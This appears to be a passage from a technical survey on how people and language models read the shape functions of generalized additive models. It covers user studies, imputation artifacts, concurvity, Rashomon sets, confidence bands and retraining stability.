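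The 86.4% figure is for ratings averaged over about a dozen people, which cancels out much of their disagreement. Individual judgments are harder to predict. When participants chose which of two plots took more effort to read, the formula matched their choice 75.4% of the time, contradicted it 15.6% of the time, and rated the plots equal in the rest. But the average ratings matched these choices only 80.3% of the time, so counting kinks predicts a person's choice nearly as well as other people's ratings do. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* proposes adjusting a GAM to the individual user, which makes sense if readers differ this much.

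The researchers suggest that kinks may be a better measure than the visual chunks psychologists use. The evidence is weak, since the two measures differ by less than one percentage point when both are on a logarithmic scale. They also measure almost the same thing, because a continuous curve with four kinks has five stretches.

The number of kinks doesn't reflect their size, so a wobble that changes the score by 0.01 counts as much as a reversal that changes it by 2. A plot that rises in 40 uneven steps has no kinks, so its predicted effort is 1.72, the same as for a straight line.

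The study also leaves out much of what reading a model involves. Participants rated and compared separate plots, but did not have to combine the plots of several features from one model. They did not know what the features were, and they saw no heat maps or categorical features. The formula also has no rule for adding up the effort of 20 plots. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and say that effort is only one aspect of interpretability. They also report a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values on the plots with higher predicted effort, which is better evidence about understanding than the ratings are.

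### COGAM and the trade-off between load and accuracy

The kinks study builds on *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020), which was meant to let developers choose how much mental work it takes to read a model's display. *COGAM* estimates this cognitive load by counting visual chunks. A curve has one more chunk than it has turning points, and straight lines and bars have their own weights.

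Their program simplifies a GAM by dropping the features that carry the least information about the outcome, replacing the straightest of the remaining curves with straight lines, and smoothing the rest. A single bar chart then shows the slopes of the straight lines, and only the curved features keep their own plots. The program produces many models by varying how many features it drops or straightens, and the developer picks one that balances load and accuracy. On two of four datasets, the best compromises were about as accurate as the full GAM, with a load about as low as that of a linear model with few features. On another, accuracy fell along with the load.

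To set the weights, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people while they memorised one of 27 displays. Each additional curved plot increased the time, but with the number of curved plots held fixed, additional chunks went with slightly shorter times. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied, so they converted plots into chunks at a fixed ratio, which gave each chunk a positive weight. The timings are therefore good evidence that more plots take longer to study, but not that a curve with more turns takes longer.

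In the main experiment, 130 people saw a sparse linear model of Boston house prices, 131 saw a COGAM and 120 saw a full GAM. They studied the display for as long as they liked and then drew the relationships from memory. After that they got the display back and worked out how much the price would change if a feature moved from one value to another.

| Result | Sparse linear model | COGAM | Full GAM |
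|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent studying | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Accuracy of recall | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Error in the effect of a change | Largest | In between | Smallest |

The full GAM was the hardest to memorise, but participants answered most accurately when they had it at hand. With a curve, a reader can find two heights and subtract one from the other. With a bar, the reader has to multiply the slope by the change, and participants complained about this arithmetic and about negative slopes. A developer who judged the displays by study time alone would therefore reject the full GAM.

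People's ratings of their own mental effort did not differ significantly between the three displays, although their study times did. Each person saw only one display and so had nothing to compare it with, whereas participants in the kinks study each rated 32 plots. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with self-reported effort.

All these results come from people with better-than-average graph skills. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the main survey, 398 passed its chart-reading test. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users are not equipped well enough to interpret such explanations, which is a serious limitation if the readers are meant to include patients or loan applicants.

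### Doctors who could read the plots but disagreed about them

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested a GA2M on doctors, who might have to approve such a model. The model predicts deaths in intensive care and has 34 curves and 34 heat maps. The team picked four of each, and half of these eight plots contradicted medical knowledge. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute video about such models, then answered questions about each selected plot using a tool that showed exact values under the mouse pointer.

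The doctors answered 91% of questions correctly when they had to read the risk for a given measurement or find a measurement with a given risk. They also judged whether statements about each plot were true, for example that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30, and were right 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so if the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about two thirds of the answers. They typically rated their own understanding as "certain".

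The doctors made no more errors with heat maps than with curves. This seems to conflict with the CALM study, where people using a GA2M's plots got only a third of the questions right. The results probably differ because the doctors' questions involved one plot at a time, while participants in the CALM study had to combine a curve with several heat maps to find the effect of one feature.

Hegselmann and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each plot should stay in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some doctors kept many of the plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only the plots that matched their medical knowledge. This matters for editing models such as the one for pneumonia deaths, because two doctors can read a curve correctly and still disagree about whether to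 delete it. The edited model therefore depends on who reviews it.

Hegselmann (2022) reports a later model that predicts whether patients will return to intensive care within three days. A team of doctors checked its components and removed those they considered problematic, and the model still performed as well as black-box models. Team review at least makes doctors discuss their disagreements, but given how low agreement was in the earlier study, another team might well have removed different components.

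The 2020 study also shows that keeping a model small enough to review can reduce its performance. A GA2M with all 714 available features had an AUC of 0.872, while the doctors' version, which used 34 features, had an AUC of 0.850.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut*, an interactive display for GAMs, and watched 12 professional data scientists use it. The display shows the curves with histograms beneath them, and how the contributions add up to the prediction for any single case. Each participant explored two models, with about ten questions for each dataset, such as how an extra bedroom would change a house's price. All of them answered the questions successfully, although GAMs were new to them. One noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a list sometimes made up a considerable part of a prediction, as in the hospital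 readmission model.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the display helped. It also found that participants readily thought of reasons for what they saw without first asking whether it was correct, a problem that its questions did not measure.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested for this by planting faults. In the Adult census data, they changed the age of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000 to 38, the average. Software that fills in missing values with the average can introduce the same fault. The model then learned that being 38 greatly raises the chance of a high income, which appeared as a spike in its age plot. Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model, six with an EBM's plots and five with SHAP plots of a black box. Kaur and colleagues gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

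| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to predict current incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to guide improvements | 8 of 11 |

Participants were asked outright whether the model would work on current data and how to improve it using 20 misclassified cases, which nearly gave away the last two problems. They had to become suspicious of the other four on their own, and most did not. One participant who used the EBM read the plot correctly, noting the strong effect of being 38, but added: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out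 of 7.

A larger survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools. Participants using the EBM answered more questions about the plots correctly than those using SHAP, and reported less mental effort. This is evidence in favour of GAMs, although the two groups saw different models because SHAP was too slow to run on the EBM.

Kaur and colleagues also asked participants what the axes meant. For the vertical axis of the single-feature plots, 1.9% gave an accurate description and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% repeated the label, and the rest did not understand it. Participants who got it wrong often took the score for the model's prediction or for the person's actual income class. A reader who mistakes log-odds for a probability can still find the highest point of a curve, but doesn't know what its height means. These percentages combine both tools, so EBM users alone may have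 done better. However, all participants had some experience of machine learning and access to a tutorial.

The researchers showed some participants displays with swapped feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to use it. The drop in confidence left EBM users more sceptical than SHAP users. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants considered the models ready for deployment.

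Participants with more experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower ratings for deployment, but experience did not guarantee an accurate reading. One participant with four years of experience saw no "red flags" in a display with swapped names. Another, with only two months, objected to the spike in the late thirties because the people in that group would grow older. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted interpretability tools, so the problem is not limited to this survey.

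### Language models as readers of curves

A language model can also read a shape function if it receives the heights as text. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, using 31 graphs from EBMs. They supplied one graph at a time, which additivity allows, because the whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once.

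| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the height at a given value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a monotone graph | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also called 9 of 50 non-monotone graphs monotone, so nearly half of the graphs it called monotone were not. Most of these misclassified graphs were very close to monotone.

When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 for surprising patterns in the pneumonia model, it noted that predicted risk fell when creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, rose above about 5. It suggested that the data might include too few such patients, or that they might have received more aggressive care. A clinician judged the answer accurate and potentially useful. Both explanations are plausible, but the curve cannot show which is right. A language model that can explain any pattern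 may encourage the habit Hohman and colleagues saw in people, unless someone checks its explanations against the data.

Bordt and colleagues altered some of the models to test whether GPT-4 was reading the graphs or relying on its training data. They swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 then reported that being male improved the chance of survival, and called this counterintuitive. They also turned every curve upside down in a model that identifies a species of iris. GPT-4's description changed to match, but it only recommended further validation and didn't mention that the model contradicted well-known facts about the flower. In these examples, GPT-4 described the curves reliably but pointed out their errors less reliably.

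Language models have improved a lot since then, so GPT-4's scores are mainly of historical interest. Altered curves are still a good test for newer models, because a model must use the curves to describe them correctly. A newer model can still fail when its input lacks the information it needs, as GPT-5.4 did with the printed text of EBMs.

### When a simpler curve leads to a worse inference

The paper that proposed the kinks formula suggests that developers use it while building a model, to make its plots easier to read without losing accuracy. Many kinks are only noise, and removing those helps readers, but removing others would hide the only visible sign of a fault.

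Suppose an age curve rises to a peak at 50 and then falls, with a narrow spike at 38 on the way up. The spike adds a maximum and a minimum, so the curve has three kinks and a predicted effort of 3.63, compared with one kink and 2.68 without the spike. The smoother plot is easier to read, but nobody would suspect from it that the software had filled in missing ages.

In Kaur and colleagues' data, a developer who had to keep accuracy unchanged probably couldn't remove the spike, because it affects many people. Patterns that affect few people, such as the one at long payment delays in the Taiwanese credit data, are much easier to remove. If only a handful of pneumonia patients had very high creatinine, a developer could flatten the fall in their predicted risk with almost no loss of accuracy, and readers would have no reason to ask how the hospital had treated those patients.

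## What an exact plot leaves open: other curves that predict as well, and patterns in the data

Kaur and colleagues' plot correctly drew the model's spike at age 38, but it still misled people because many of the high earners shown at that age were not 38. An exact plot is faithful to the model but doesn't guarantee data fidelity, the degree to which the fitted curves match the patterns that generated the data. The data may support several quite different sets of curves, or the fitting method may favour certain shapes regardless of the data. An exact plot is therefore not enough for readers who expect to learn about the real world from a "transparent" model, yet in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang and colleagues complain that papers often present their fitted curves as real-world findings.

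### Features that can stand in for each other

Centring settles the height of each curve, so nobody can move a constant from one curve to another. It doesn't stop whole shapes from moving. Suppose that a lender predicts repayment from age and years in work, and that everyone in the training data started work at 20 and never stopped. The average age is 40. These three models (with invented numbers) then fit the data equally well:

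| Model | Age curve | Years-in-work curve | Aged 50, 30 years in work | Aged 50, 5 years in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 × (age − 40) | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 × (years − 20) | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| C | −0.04 × (age − 40) | 0.08 × (years − 20) | +0.4 | −1.6 |

All the curves are centred and each model's plots are exact, yet age helps in model A, makes no difference in B and hurts in C. These are three different models, as the last column shows, whereas the three sets of plots for the two drugs all belonged to one model, and any possible patient got the same score from each set. A test set from the same population can't reveal the difference between A, B and C, because nobody in it has worked for only 5 years by the age of 50.

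Statisticians call this situation concurvity. It occurs when a function of one feature can be approximated by a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ sum of hⱼ(xⱼ) over the other features j

For any number Δ, the model can then add Δ times the left side to one curve and subtract Δ times the right side from the others:

score ≈ β₀ + [fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δ·hᵢ(xᵢ)] + sum over the other features of [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δ·hⱼ(xⱼ)]

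In the lending example, h is age − 40 for the first feature and years − 20 for the second, and these two values are equal for each person in the data. Setting Δ to −0.04 turns model A into B, and setting it to −0.08 turns A into C.

The functions can be curved, so a table of correlations between the raw features may not reveal the problem. Flexible curves make the problem worse because they give the model more functions to shift from one feature to another.

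Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data from earlier work by Kovács. Three features, X₁, X₂ and X₃, are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the program calculates four more from them with a little noise. One of these is X₅ = X₃² + noise. The outcome is

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

Only X₁, X₅ and X₆ affect Y directly. But X₅ is nearly X₃², so X₅³ is nearly X₃⁶, and a curve for X₃ can do the work of the curve for X₅. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on three sets of features, with five runs for each:

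| Features | Average test error | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |

The noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model can get its error much below 0.5. The two smaller models differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same model do. An analyst with only the third model would see a clear curve for X₃ and no sign of X₅. If someone raised X₅ without changing the other features, Y would rise, but the model would predict no change.

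### Penalising correlated curves

In model C, the curves for age and years in work pull in opposite directions and partly cancel. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose training neural additive models with a penalty against this:

λ × average over all pairs of features of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)|

The penalty applies to correlations between the features' contributions, not their raw values. Exact concurvity is provably impossible among curves whose contributions are all uncorrelated. The penalty would be large for model C, whose two contributions have a correlation of −1. It can't distinguish A from B, because each has a flat curve, which leaves nothing to correlate.

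This matches what Siems and colleagues found when they gave the network two identical features. It used both without the penalty but relied on one with it, and either feature was equally likely to be the one used. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the penalised network was more likely to rely on that one.

They then trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on the Californian house prices, changing only the random starting weights. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, so both features looked more influential than they were. With the penalty, both curves were nearly flat, and the importance of most correlated features varied less from run to run, but the average test error rose noticeably, by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

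The steadier plots still involve an arbitrary choice. Under the penalty, the importance scores for longitude and latitude fell into two clusters, which suggests that some networks relied mainly on longitude and others on latitude. An analyst who trains only one network gets tidy plots that don't show that another run might have relied mainly on the other coordinate.

Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated curves can still mislead. Their example is

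y = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Raising x₁ by one unit adds 0.9 to y as long as x₁ is the smaller of the two, and subtracts 0.1 once it is the larger. As they strengthened the penalty, the fitted curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a nonlinear way.

That is possible because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If Z is as likely to be positive as negative, Z and |Z| have a correlation of zero, even though Z determines |Z|. When Siems and colleagues tested the penalty on these two features, it reduced the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, yet one contribution was still roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects curved relationships. Even that would not produce a correct curve for x₁ in their example, since the effect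 of x₁ depends on x₂ and the model has no interaction term.

### Three accounts of reoffending

Different training methods can also give different results on real data. Chang and colleagues, whose sparse and dense EBMs differed on race in the COMPAS data, compared two more kinds of GAM on the same defendants. One uses splines. The other, the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), penalises every difference between neighbouring heights on a curve, so its curves stay flat unless a jump improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

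The spline model showed a strong effect of race, and the greedy EBM showed almost none. FLAM also showed a strong effect of race, but its curve for how long a defendant had stayed in jail was flat, while the spline model's rose steeply. The AUCs were 0.743 for the spline model, 0.742 for FLAM and 0.745 for the greedy EBM, and each varied by about 0.015 between runs. Choosing the most accurate model would mean choosing the one that shows almost no effect of race, based on a difference that the next run could easily reverse.

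Part of the disagreement about length of stay may come from a lack of data. Chang and colleagues observe that splines extrapolate too confidently where there are few cases, and give this curve as an example. The disagreement about race is harder to dismiss, because other features can carry much of the same information.

Such disagreements are common when outcomes are hard to predict. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) says that equally accurate alternatives are common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) also attributes these alternatives to noise, and concludes that where there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. This helps people who want a readable model, but it doesn't tell them which readable model to believe.

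### The drop in risk at an average oxygen reading

Chang and colleagues also trained GAMs to predict deaths among 24,508 intensive care patients in MIMIC-II, a public hospital dataset. One feature, the P/F ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. Low values indicate poor lung function, and values around 1,000 are healthy. The EBM's curve fell as the ratio rose, as expected, but had a deep, narrow drop at 332.

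That number was the average P/F ratio, which whoever prepared the data had filled in wherever the measurement was missing. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) puts the average at 323.6 and reports that 60% of patients had no measurement. Doctors usually skip it in healthier patients. If colour returns quickly to a pinched fingertip, for example, there is little reason to measure the ratio. The drop therefore reflects a large group of fairly healthy people whose ratio had not been measured.

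FLAM also found the drop, but the spline model could not bend sharply enough to fit it, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. The EBM's curve is more faithful to the data than the spline's, and its odd shape gives a reader a reason to investigate. A reader who took that shape as a fact about lungs would still be wrong, because a measured ratio of 323 is a sign of poor lung function.

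The model makes the same mistake. Suppose 600 patients have the filled-in value and 5% of them die, while 10 patients have a measured ratio of about 323 and 20% of them die (these numbers are invented). The bin then has 32 deaths among 610 patients, a rate of 5.2%, so the model gives the 10 sick patients almost the same low prediction as the healthy ones. Accuracy barely drops because there are so few sick patients.

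Chen and colleagues point out that editing the curve can't solve this, because any height assigned to 323 applies to both groups. They recommend retraining with a separate code, such as −1, for missing values. Editing does work for heart rate in the pneumonia data, where missing values were coded as 0. The model added 0.22 to the score for rates between 38 and 125 and subtracted 0.04 for the code 0. Chen and colleagues lowered the curve in that range to match the value at 0. No training case had a rate in that range, so the edit didn't contradict any evidence.

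Replacing a feature's missing values with its average leaves a visible mark on the curve at that average. Chen and colleagues built a program that looks for this mark. Filling gaps with the average doesn't change the average, so the program can find the bin that contains it. It flags that bin if the curve bends unusually sharply there compared with the other bins in the model. The program flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, where the researchers had not noticed a small spike by eye.

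More advanced ways of filling in missing values can be harder to detect. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements. The missing P/F ratios were probably close to 1,000, but both methods gave many patients much lower values. This lowered the predicted risk for ratios from 0 to about 800, with no single deep drop. A reader would probably find this curve more plausible than the one with the drop, though its error affects more patients.

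### Dips in the blood pressure curve

In the same dataset, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors use these round numbers as treatment thresholds, so patients just above one get more aggressive care and die less often. The spline model and FLAM showed none of the dips. If the dips are real, this is a clear advantage for tree-based models.

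Another experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt these treatment effects. Chang and colleagues kept the patients' real measurements but replaced the deaths with artificial outcomes drawn from a spline model, so the true blood pressure curve was smooth and contained no treatment effects. The tree-based models still drew an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175, two of the three places where the paper had reported treatment effects.

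The original dips could still be genuine. They may be deeper than the false ones, and the explanation is medically plausible. But the evidence is much weaker than for the P/F ratio, where the drop is exactly at the average and the missing measurements explain it. An analyst could generate artificial outcomes from the smooth curve 100 times, fit an EBM to each set, and see how often a dip as deep as the original appears at 175. Treatment records would be better evidence, since they could show whether care changes at these pressures.

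Black-box models, like GAMs, can favor jumps or smoothness. In simulations by Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022, *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*), boosted trees recovered jumpy relationships better than neural networks did, while neural networks were better at recovering smooth ones.

### Two measures of data fidelity

Nobody knows the true curves in a real dataset, so Chang and colleagues measure data fidelity indirectly. Their first measure uses statistical bias, the part of a model's error that remains after averaging its predictions over many training samples. They set aside 15% of the data for testing, train five models on random halves of the rest, and average the predictions. The error of that average contains bias and unavoidable noise, and the noise is the same for every method, so the method with the lowest error has the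 least bias. They repeat this eight times and rank the methods on each of ten datasets.

The measure depends only on predictions, so it cannot distinguish between models that make the same predictions with different curves. Models A, B and C above would have identical bias on the lender's data, although at most one of them can have the right curve for age.

The second measure compares the curves directly. The researchers keep the real features but generate artificial outcomes from a fitted GAM, whose curves they treat as the truth. They train each method on these outcomes and add up the differences between its curves and the true ones. A method tends to do best when its own kind of model generated the outcomes, so they run the test with five generators: an EBM, XGBoost limited to one split per tree (which makes it a GAM), FLAM, splines and logistic regression. For each generator, the best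 method scores 100 and the worst scores 0. A method's fidelity on a dataset is its lowest score across the five generators.

| Method | Average AUC, ten datasets | Rank for low bias | Worst-case fidelity, six datasets | Worst-case fidelity, MIMIC-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost as a GAM | 0.866 | 1 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 2 | 53.8 | 62.9 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 3.5 (tied) | 38.1 | 61.2 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 3.5 (tied) | 35.1 | 72.7 |
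| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 5 | 20.3 | 0 |

The fidelity scores are relative to the competing methods, so 52.2 doesn't mean that half of each curve was right. A score of 0 means that the method came last for at least one generator. The EBM scored 0 on a small breast cancer dataset, where logistic regression did best with 42.5.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs such as the EBM, based on a sum of ranks that covers accuracy, feature density and anomaly detection as well as fidelity. Their fidelity measures alone show little difference between the EBM and splines, which tie on bias and differ by only three points in the worst case. On MIMIC-II, the dataset with the suspicious drops, splines score higher than the EBM. Three of the five generators also produce step curves, so a smooth method has more chances of a bad result than a tree-based one.

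A spline model chosen because it predicts well is more likely to have misleading curves than an EBM chosen for the same reason, especially when the true pattern has jumps. Chang and colleagues compared each method's rank for accuracy with its rank for fidelity on thirty of the artificial datasets, counting only the cases where fidelity was worse. The average gap was 1.22 places for splines and 0.47 for the EBM.

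### Showing many good models at once

If several sets of curves fit the data about equally well, a developer can show more than one. Zhang and colleagues favour this solution and cite Zhong and colleagues' work on sparse GAMs. Researchers call a collection of near-best models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Once the positions of the steps in its curves are fixed, a sparse GAM is a list of heights, or a point in a space with one dimension per height. The good models, for example those with a loss at most 1% above the minimum, form a rounded region around the best one. Zhong and colleagues fit the largest ellipsoid they can inside that region. A program can then draw thousands of good models from the ellipsoid without training any of them.

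The set of good models can show that a conclusion holds for all of them. In data on diabetes in 768 women, even the good model that relied least on blood glucose relied on it heavily. The set can also show that a good model doesn't need a particular detail. The best model's curve for blood pressure had a jump at about 60, but when Zhong and colleagues asked for a curve that never rises, the program found one in the set in 0.04 seconds. A reader who had seen only the best model might have looked for a medical reason for the jump.

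They also examined the drop in the P/F ratio curve. Of 10,000 models drawn from the set, 7,012 had a drop at about 330, and in some of the others the curve jumped up there instead. The program draws models evenly from the ellipsoid, without favoring those that fit slightly better, so the 70% share is not the probability that the drop is real.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the curve can vary so much because its bin contains only 0.012% of the patients (about three people). That is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that 60% of patients share the average value. The two papers may have prepared the data differently, or the nearly empty bin may lie next to the crowded one. Whatever the reason, the explanation for the drop came from counting patients and finding out how their values got into the file, not from counting models.

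Comparing the models in a Rashomon set can't reveal an error that all of them learned from the same data. Three different methods learned the misleading asthma effect from the pneumonia records, and if 10,000 more models had agreed, the effect would have looked even more reliable.

Readers also have more plots to understand. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a person could comprehend so many possible models, and they hope for a carefully designed display. The range of each feature's importance is a useful summary, but it does not show how the curves depend on each other. In the lending example, the importance of either age or years in work could be zero, but no good model ignores both.

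### Uncertainty bands

A developer can instead draw a band around a single curve to show how much it might change with new data. The usual method is bootstrapping, which retrains the model many times on random resamples of the data. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, object that this takes a lot of computing and has only a heuristic justification.

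They change the training so that they can calculate the bands directly. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones. Their version keeps a running average instead:

new curve = (b − 1)/b × old curve + λ/b × new tree

where b is the number of the training round and λ is the learning rate. Fang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the errors in the resulting curve follow a normal distribution as the dataset grows, once they correct for the shrinkage that averaging causes. That gives a confidence interval at every point. The calculation works on the bins of each feature, usually a few hundred at most, so the cost of computing an interval does not grow with the number of cases.

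Several examples in this section violate the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the outcome is a sum of single-feature curves plus noise, that the curves don't jump, and that the cases are spread out, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite. The 60 per cent of patients who share one P/F ratio violate the density condition, and the drop they cause violates the condition on jumps. In the lender's data, years in work is always age minus 20, so all the borrowers lie on a single line, which also violates the density condition. The bands may still be useful in such cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

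Separate bands can also mislead when features overlap. Different resamples of the lender's data could favour model A, B or C, so both curves would get wide bands that include zero. A reader might conclude that neither feature matters, even though the data show clearly that they matter together.

Histograms beneath the curves would show the cluster of data points at the average P/F ratio. But each histogram covers only one feature, so they wouldn't show that nobody in the lender's data was 50 with only 5 years in work. To see that, a developer would need to plot age against years in work.

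### Whether the curves survive retraining

Some recent work measures directly how much the curves change when a model is updated. Insurers retrain their pricing models often, and experts may lose trust if the plots tell a different story every year. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, propose the mean squared shape function distance:

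distance = sum over all curves and heat maps of the average of (new height − old height)²

The average is taken over the cases in the data. If the ages in the lending example have a standard deviation of 10 years, each curve contributes 0.04² × 100 = 0.16 to the distance between models A and B, for a total of 0.32. The square root is 0.57 on the scale of the score, even though both models give every borrower in the data the same prediction.

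Côté and Côté trained models on 70% of each of three public sets of car insurance records, then retrained them after adding the rest. They split the records at random, so the population did not change between the two versions, and any movement in the curves came from sampling, tuning and the training itself. Averaged over three outcomes (the number of claims, the cost per claim and the total cost), the rankings on one dataset of 163,212 policyholders were:

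| Model | Stability of curves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| EBM | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spline GAM | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| XGBoost | not applicable | 2.0 |

Most of the spline model's instability in predicting the number of claims came from one end of the vehicle-age curve, where there were few vehicles. The EBM's instability was spread over many terms. Several of the least stable terms were heat maps that appeared in only one of the two versions, because the program had selected different pairs of features. As in the lending example, Côté and Côté found that large changes in the curves did not always change the predictions much, since changes in different curves could offset each other.

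Starting the new model from the old one's predictions instead of from scratch could make the EBM's curves steadier. It cut the root of the distance by about half or more in eight of nine combinations of dataset and outcome, usually with less than a 1% loss of performance. Keeping the old settings also helped in most cases.

A stable curve can still misrepresent the true relationship, though. The linear model ranked first partly because a straight line can't change much, and it would be just as stable if the true relationship were curved. Starting from the old predictions keeps the new curves close to the old ones, including any mistakes in them. Instability is more informative. If a curve changes direction when the program adds more cases from the same population, nobody should explain its direction as a fact about the world.

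### Claiming only to describe the model

A developer can avoid most of these problems by claiming only that the plots show how this model calculates its predictions, not why patients die or borrowers repay. Zhang and colleagues accept that this can be enough for automated decisions, where people mainly need the model to behave predictably. They consider it unsafe to rely on a single set of features for insight into the data, even if that set gives the lowest error.

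The plots do describe the model exactly, and that is useful. An auditor can check whether a lender's model uses race as an input, and a hospital can find the drop at 323 before a doctor relies on it. But people usually also read the plots as evidence of patterns in the data. Chang and colleagues list research on air pollution, nutrition, ecology and COVID-19 that used GAMs to find such patterns, typically with a single fitting method, and ask how many of the findings would have held under a different method.

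Even explanations of individual decisions depend on which of the equally good models the developer chose. The lender can truthfully tell a 50-year-old with 30 years in work that age raised the score by 0.4 if it uses model A, or that age lowered the score by 0.4 if it uses model C. The applicant's total score is the same under both models.
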